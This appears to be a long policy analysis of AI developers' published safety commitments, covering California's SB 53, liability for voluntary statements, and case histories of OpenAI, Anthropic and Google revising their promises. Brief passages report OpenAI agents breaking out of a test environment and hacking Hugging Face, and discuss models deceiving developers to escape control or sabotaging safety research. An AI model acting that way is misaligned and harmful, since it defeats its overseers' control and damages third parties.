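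Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change to their frameworks and its direction, as well as explaining why they made the revisions. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its main safety policy. For one revision that Zhu checked, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left two of them hard to identify. But Anthropic didn't publish a marked-up copy of its largest revision. It has also withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework, so outsiders can't check its list of changes to that document.

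SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the act, but a promise that appears only in another policy may not be enforceable in the same way. Readers of Anthropic's two documents therefore need to know which one contains a promise, as well as what the company promised.

#### The first alleged breach

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026 and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

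OpenAI denied breaking the law, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company interpreted its framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such independence, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

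The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 had made a disagreement over a company's own policy a possible legal violation, but the outcome might depend on a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, stressed how little the law requires, since a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

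#### An attack outside the law

In a more serious event in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply.

The likely reason is the act's definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe means at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation meant to provoke the behaviour. An attack on another company during a cybersecurity test, with no injuries and moderate damage, can fall outside every part of the definition. The law therefore did not require a report of an event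 from which officials would have learned a lot about the risk of something worse.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Both motives fit the example at the start of this section, in which a company accepts a duty more readily if its rivals must accept it too.

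#### What officials could verify

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers submit. It doesn't authorise the office to inspect a company, test a model or order an audit. When a company reports that its internal models pose little risk, officials have to rely on its summary and any other information they can find.

The public has less information than the state because California's public records law exempts incident reports and risk summaries. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines information about incidents and removes companies' names. Readers may learn how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which developers reported them or which reported none.

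*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers write stricter rules. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, because they know the most about their systems, and public bodies then verify it. The study focuses more on how to implement such laws than on measuring compliance. It treats basic choices as still open a year after the act passed, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports, which gives them useful experience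 but also an interest in how the law develops.

The state reached a similar view of the gaps. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations under which California, instead of each company, would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also wants to:

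- cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours
- protect contractors and former employees who report problems
- make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development
- license auditors, and perhaps have officials assign them to companies

The last idea addresses a conflict of interest. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers will keep working with them. The proposal on computing power would be the state's first real step toward disclosure of the pace of AI progress. If the race models are right, it matters a great deal whether rivals or only officials would see those figures.

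These were proposals, and the legislature wasn't due back until December. In the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Such a suit could give developers a stronger reason to be careful than a disclosure penalty would, because damages can grow with the harm.

### When a voluntary statement becomes binding

Companies are also legally responsible for what they choose to publish. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision to buy. The FTC can act against a business that publishes a false privacy policy or safety promise, even if the business had no duty to publish one.

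The best-known example is Facebook, which the FTC charged in 2011 with telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook agreed to a settlement that ordered it to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. A voluntary statement had become binding, but the penalty took eight years, mostly because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. Such a slow process would do little to deter an AI developer that expects a race to end in two years.

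On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. The commission can compel companies to hand over internal records, so it could compare a developer's published claims with what its staff did.

Securities law is stricter but covers fewer statements. If a company sells shares to the public and its registration statement contains a material falsehood, buyers can recover their losses under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic is liable in this way for the description of its trust and its founders' votes in its registration statement, so a rival has good reason to consult that document first.

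Mission statements mostly escape legal liability. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken the company's ethics code, and shareholders sued because the company had promoted the code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that such codes are inherently aspirational. Courts would probably treat "benefit all of humanity" similarly, but "the trust elects three directors" is a factual claim that can be true or false.

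Even a precise false statement may go unpunished if the people it harms are not shareholders. Shareholders can recover money they lost because of a falsehood. If a developer skipped tests it had promised and its share price rose, shareholders would have no loss to claim, however much danger the company had created for others.

### What mandated disclosure has achieved elsewhere

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in their windows, based on an inspector's score. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 per cent.

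For years restaurant hygiene grading was a standard example of successful disclosure, but its reported health benefit has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data and found no reliable effect on illness, though customers may still have cared about the grades. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. It fell in much the same way in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

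The evidence that disclosure works is stronger for drinking water. A 1996 American law made water suppliers report on quality to their customers every year, and larger suppliers had to post the report to them. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that requiring larger suppliers to post the reports cut their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

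Households can't normally switch water supplier, but the suppliers improved anyway, perhaps because managers feared complaints and political pressure. Disclosure can therefore work even when people have little choice about what they use, as many do with AI. However, the suppliers were reporting the results of required tests against legal limits, whereas AI developers choose most of their own tests and thresholds.

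Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that such successes are rare. They examined rules meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions when dealing with specialists, such as choosing a mortgage or agreeing to surgery. These rules work only if lawmakers require the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well. Most people don't read the documents, and many couldn't interpret them. Lawmakers still keep adding requirements because disclosure sounds reasonable and costs the government little. Each new document leaves people with less attention for the others.

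Much of this criticism doesn't apply to SB 53. Few consumers will read a safety framework, but researchers, journalists, officials and rival companies will, and there are only about a dozen frameworks. The Midas Project, a small group, could make its allegation because it had compared a framework with a release. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about lawmakers is harder to dismiss. SB 53 became law without the audits that had been proposed, and legislators may feel less urgency about requiring safety once they have required disclosure.

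There are few AI companies, and their disclosures have expert readers, but AI development lacks several things that helped in Massachusetts. Developers have no common measure of safety comparable to a limit on bacteria in water. Serious accidents are rare, so a careless company may have a clean record for years. Auditors under Illinois's law, or California's if the legislature accepts the panel's advice, could do some of the independent checking.

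California already collects incident reports on a fixed timetable, so it could supply part of a common measure. But it removes companies' names from its annual report, which means customers, recruits and rivals can't use the report to treat one developer differently from another.

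## Case histories of published promises under competitive pressure

California's law is too new to show how a company treats a promise over several years, but some voluntary promises are older. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published one that attracted wide attention, and each later changed it when keeping it would have meant giving up money or risking its competitive position.

### OpenAI's mission and Charter

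OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, as a non-profit research company that would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The next day, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted a sentence from OpenAI's website that said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy of the press release in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, has the same wording. On OpenAI's own page, still dated 2015, the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely". An editor may have trimmed it for style, but people who read only OpenAI's copy won't know that the sentence once contained a safety condition.

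In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI and help it instead. But the Charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would be insufficient.

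Staying at the front of AI development took more money than a charity could easily raise. In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the non-profit's control, explaining that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI was still citing the cap as a safeguard in 2023, but abolished it in 2025.

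#### The restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. Investors were pressing for a change, and under its funding agreement SoftBank could invest billions less if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

Because OpenAI had published its purpose, many people could object. Former employees, academics and charities wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, and quoted OpenAI's founding documents. Twelve former employees also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that the Charter had served mainly to attract and keep idealistic staff. He had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his account is still a reason for caution about the support claim, because a charter can attract recruits without restraining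 the company.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control after all, and said it decided this after talks with both attorneys general. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, with the non-profit owning about 26 per cent and Microsoft 27 per cent.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the conditions on which she agreed not to oppose the change:

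- The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must disregard stockholders' financial interests.
- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- OpenAI must tell Jennings in advance about significant changes to its governance.

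California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar safety commitments and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. The condition on directors is stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance competing interests, and the committee is more independent than OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group.

The attorneys general had this power because OpenAI was a charity with a legal purpose in its certificate of incorporation, not because of the Charter, which is only a web page. The Charter did help others explain to the public what was at stake, and publicity may have made it easier for the two attorneys general to press for concessions.

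#### The changing mission

American charities must describe their mission in a public tax return every year, so outsiders can compare the wording over time. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Its 2023 return still referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that in the 2024 return OpenAI cut the statement down to the aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity.

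Critics saw the loss of "safely" as a retreat. But the shorter sentence closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, which addresses safety separately, so a milder interpretation is possible. The words about financial return were harder to keep because the business now had stockholders who expected one.

The status of the promise to assist a rival is less clear. OpenAI's principles of April 2026 leave it out, and Euronews concluded that the company would no longer step aside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that month that artificial general intelligence "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody held it alone. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted that the principles put more emphasis on economic benefits than the Charter had. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the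 promise intact, so a rival can't tell from the two documents whether OpenAI considers itself bound.

#### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board after three years and sued in 2024. He accused fellow co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and the for-profit conversion undone. He also wanted Altman off the board. Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* reports that OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get sole control.

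After a three-week trial, the jury took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the case. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that Musk last contributed four years before he sued, and that jurors never reached the question of whether the founders had broken promises to him. Michigan Public (2026) similarly says the jury sidestepped the heart of the case.

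The outcome therefore leaves open whether a founding mission binds a developer. According to The Next Web, it also leaves open whether donors to a non-profit AI laboratory have the right to challenge its conversion under charitable trust law.

The case shows a practical weakness in relying on donors to enforce a mission. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages. A donor who sues after the first stage may have too little to complain about, but waiting until the last risks missing the deadline to sue. Public announcements can even work against donors by making it harder for them to claim they didn't know about a change. The attorneys general avoided this problem by acting before the restructuring was complete, when OpenAI still needed their cooperation.

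### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could scale faster than it could meet the safety procedures for the relevant level.

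In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. The version of the policy in force until early 2026 still began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

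| Version | In force from | Change most relevant to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause or delay if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise; allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the list of attackers that Level 3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promises delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
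| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |

The first version had some effect on what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) credits it with making safeguards a condition of launching models, which pushed staff to develop better filters for dangerous requests. In May 2025 the company activated its Level 3 safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls reasonable cost. This account is the company's own, but the filters exist, and outside testers have attacked them.

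Anthropic also adjusted its requirements. In 2024, it extended the interval between tests just after finishing one round three days late. It said more time would avoid rushed work, and its policy page disclosed this lapse and several others. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect eight days before Anthropic activated Level 3, made that level's security standard easier to meet. It excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that Level 3 security had to withstand, whereas the previous version had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

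#### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the policy, dated 24 February 2026, promises a delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

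Neither promise applies if one serious rival is close behind and careless, as in Bostrom's case of the team that needs six more months for safety work. Anthropic promises full care only when it is well ahead, which is also when the self-interested leader in the 2013 race model takes full care. A rival therefore learns little from Anthropic's first promise that it couldn't have predicted.

The second promise may be more useful, because it rewards rivals for being careful and resembles the two-sided agreements that did well in Han and colleagues' model. But a single careless competitor cancels it. It also depends on Anthropic knowing how safe its rivals are, and developers disclose too little about their conduct for anyone to be sure.

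Anthropic can change the policy quickly. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company need only publish the new text by the day it takes effect. A rival that relied on this promise to plan a year of safety work could therefore lose the promise's protection without advance notice.

#### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

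Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave three further reasons. Tests had often failed to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And some safeguards needed for more dangerous models might be impossible for a company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so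 loosely that it was sure to comply, but argued that this would have defeated their purpose.

Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The financial pressure has grown since. By November 2026 the company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). During a long pause, Anthropic would still have to pay for this computing but would have less use for it.

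Mowshowitz summarised the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. He reports that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, and that some now dismiss every laboratory's safety promises as worthless.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier texts had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers made none. The post accepts that readers could easily have thought that Anthropic had bound itself.

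Both accounts can be right. The small print allowed the change, but Anthropic had promoted the promise as unilateral and as the most notable part of the document. A rival or recruit who read only the prominent statements would have overestimated how firmly Anthropic was committed.

Critics had limited means to object. After readers pointed out ambiguities in version 3.0, Anthropic clarified two passages in version 3.1 but did not restore the unconditional promise. Lawmakers had already relied on the older model by the time Anthropic changed it, so the revision could not undo the published policy's influence on legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

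#### Reaching the threshold

By July 2026 Anthropic had redefined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" that the pace of progress in its models' overall capabilities has doubled, with automation of research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. For example, if effective scale had previously grown ninefold in a year, it would now have to grow about 81-fold in a year.

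Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. The evaluator METR then examined the evidence with access to confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

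On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing, which securities law required, was therefore more up to date than the policy page.

Under the earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. In that case it now plans measures such as keeping complete records of AI development and searching them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic has separate, stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

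Outsiders could notice all this because the threshold was public, but they couldn't fully check the decision. Anthropic had METR leave out forecasts for future models, among other material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that explaining what was driving the acceleration could help others go faster. This is the danger of capability disclosure in the race models, and here it limited how far anyone could verify a safety promise.

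### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google responded that June by saying it wouldn't renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's promises in a set of AI principles.

The principles listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy. These included weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Pichai said Google would still work with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity and training. He also said the company was willing to adapt its approach over time.

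This was more precise than OpenAI's mission, though "principal purpose" left room for disagreement. A cloud service that an army uses for both logistics and targeting has no single principal purpose. Employees made this kind of argument about Project Nimbus, a contract Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. In 2024 almost 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter that cited the published principles and urged the company to end its military contracts. Google didn't agree that it had broken the principles.

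On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of prohibited uses from its AI principles. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but doesn't rule out any particular use. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Google executive James Manyika explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

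By then, OpenAI had removed a general ban on military use from its usage policy, in January 2024, and Meta had opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November. If Google had kept interpreting its pledge strictly, it would have lost contracts to these competitors. In December 2025 the Defense Department launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model.

Human Rights Watch criticised Google for abandoning its own limits, and argued that the reversal showed why voluntary principles can't replace law. Employees complained that the company hadn't consulted them. Journalists noticed the change within hours, because they could compare the old page with the new one. But no official had to approve the change, whereas attorneys general had to approve OpenAI's restructuring, and nobody had an obvious right to sue. The 2018 protest succeeded when Google was short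 of AI researchers and feared losing them. By 2025 the company had recently cut thousands of jobs, which probably made employees' objections easier to ignore.

### Promises kept at a cost

All three promises are well known partly because the companies changed them, so these cases are a poor guide to how often developers keep their word. Google did keep to its principles in October 2018, four months after publishing them, when it withdrew from bidding for a Defense Department cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google said it couldn't be sure that the work would align with its principles.

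Google gave up less than $10 billion, because it was not the favourite to win. Its second stated reason for withdrawing was that it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required. Still, it publicly gave up the chance of a very large contract while the principles were new and its staff were watching.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its published limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Defense Department is a stronger example. The refusal put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk and led the government to ban Anthropic's products. In the same week, Anthropic loosened another published limit in version 3.0 because of competition.

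The difference may lie in how much a company could lose by keeping each promise. A company that refuses two uses of its product can estimate how much the customers it loses are worth, but one that promises to pause doesn't know how long the pause will last or whether it will ever catch up. The refusal was also easy to verify, since the customer knew exactly what Anthropic had declined to do. If these two cases are typical, rivals should trust narrow limits on use more than promises to stop racing, although the pressure claim depends on the latter.

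In November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay that looks more like a pause. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company moved the start of its next frontier model's main training from November to January, at least six weeks later, and reassigned more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead.

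This is a real sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start, which outsiders can't check. It is weaker evidence that a published promise binds a company, because Amodei (2026) presents it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as a voluntary first step towards laws he would like to see. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. He published this in the month of the company's share sale, when he had reasons to reassure both critics and investors.

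Anthropic has also kept smaller promises. In February 2026 it publicly set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards more effectively than all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, three months early. However, the company judged its own success, and meeting the goal did not require it to delay a product.

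### What a handful of cases can establish

One clear case is enough to show that publishing a promise does not by itself prevent a developer from withdrawing it. These histories can't show how often withdrawal happens, because the three cases were not chosen at random. Even a random sample of three would be weak evidence, since all three promises would fail one time in eight if half of all published promises survived. Zhu's study of 710 commitments is a better guide to frequency, although it covers safety frameworks and includes no missions or pledges on weapons.

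The cases also lack a comparison with unpublished policies. Google kept its pledge for more than six years, and Anthropic kept its unconditional promise for 29 months. Without publication, either might have changed course sooner or never adopted the policy.

The histories are good evidence that a third party's power can make a difference. Critics of all three companies had a text to quote, but only OpenAI's critics could take it to officials who could obstruct the change, and only OpenAI gave up a central part of its plan. Few AI developers are public charities, so most could revise a mission without facing this check. A developer that wanted such a check could give an outside body the right to approve changes to a particular promise, or at least require a long notice period before any change took effect.

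Revising a promise publicly also has some value for safety, even when nobody can stop the revision. In February, Anthropic said publicly that it would no longer pause unconditionally, more than eight months before it announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. This gave governments, employees and rivals time to plan for a developer that might continue. If the original promise had been private, they would not have known about it or been warned that it had changed. However, rivals may respond to such a warning by preparing to move faster themselves.

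## How rivals have responded to one another's published goals

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each began as an alternative to a developer whose goals were already public. Their founders felt more need to beat that developer, whereas the pressure claim implies that a developer should feel less need to beat a competitor after reading its attractive goals.

### Companies founded on distrust

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That email and others from OpenAI's early years became public through Musk's lawsuit. In 2016 Musk told his co-founders that a DeepMind victory would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".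 In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever agreed with Musk that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship", but worried that Musk could gain the same power through OpenAI.

These emails are mostly about control. Google had agreed to set up an ethics board for DeepMind but never published the names of its members, so fuller governance disclosure might have calmed some of the fears. It probably wouldn't have satisfied Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and knew its leaders personally.

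Anthropic's founders had worked under OpenAI's Charter, but its promise to help a careful rival did not persuade them to stay. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The two companies came closest to combining in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, having just dismissed Altman, discussed a merger with Anthropic. The talks arose from the crisis in OpenAI's governance, not from the Charter's promise, and no merger followed.

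Musk presented xAI in 2023 as a truth-seeking alternative to OpenAI, which he accused of becoming a closed, profit-seeking company allied with Microsoft. He incorporated xAI in March of that year, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Every new laboratory also adds a competitor. In the 2013 race model, when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, μ is 0.4 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to four raises the risk of disaster from 0.80 to 0.90. Enmity would have to fall by half to bring the risk back to 0.80.

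These histories show that published goals often fail to reassure rivals, but they leave out the people who were reassured. People who trusted DeepMind or OpenAI could join them, and nobody can count the competitors they chose not to start. Expressing distrust of an established company also helps founders recruit, and they may have wanted money or control as well. Still, Musk and Amodei both had inside knowledge of the developer they distrusted, so a better-written charter would probably have made little difference to them.

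### Announcing a race

A statement of goals can also make rivals more worried. Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages people to think in terms of winners and losers, makes careful discussion of safety harder and may start the race it describes. They treated this as a separate danger from the race itself and from the power a winner would gain.

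By this argument, a developer could publish a generous purpose and still increase the pressure on rivals by saying it intends to lead. OpenAI's Charter promises benefits for everyone and also commits the company to staying at the cutting edge.

Most later writing on the subject is about countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes an American narrative of a race with China and cites a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The paper argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, American policy meant to win a race could provoke China into joining one.

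It is hard to show that rhetoric caused anyone to race, because boasts tend to accompany real technical progress. Google's behaviour in 2022 suggests that rivals respond more to products than to rhetoric. OpenAI's Charter, which promises to benefit humanity, had been public for more than four years when ChatGPT appeared, but it did not visibly reassure Google. After ChatGPT's release, Google's managers declared a "code red", according to the New York Times, and the company announced a rival chatbot within about ten weeks. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

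### How safety frameworks spread

Rivals have sometimes copied one another's safety practices. Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework, and others followed:

| Date | Developer | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Britain was preparing a summit in November and asked leading developers for their safety policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The British summit had ended a month earlier |
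| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit opened days later |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft) | The deadline agreed in Seoul fell that month |
| 2026 | Several developers, with revised or separate texts | California's SB 53 and European rules applied |

OpenAI's framework, published three months after Anthropic's, had much the same design. It graded models from low to critical risk, and OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk remained high after safeguards, and not to further develop one whose risk remained critical. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but both companies may also have drawn partly on the work of the evaluator now called METR, which was promoting this approach to the whole industry at the time.

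Government deadlines explain the later frameworks better than copying does. Meta and xAI didn't publish theirs until the month of the deadline agreed in Seoul, almost a year and a half after Anthropic. Mistral and Z.ai also signed in Seoul but published nothing. By 2026, California law required the largest developers to publish frameworks, so copying can no longer be distinguished from compliance.

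Developers also adopted similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its own promise to delay depend on what its competitors did. Anthropic may have reached this position independently, but other companies' exceptions gave it less reason to expect those companies to wait.

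In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei describes how he thinks good practices spread. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. He calls this a "race to the top".

This mechanism differs from the one in Bostrom's pressure claim because the rival doesn't have to like or trust Anthropic. The rival adopts the practice to avoid losing staff, so the mechanism relies mostly on the support claim. It also requires a specific practice that a job candidate can name, and a general mission doesn't provide one.

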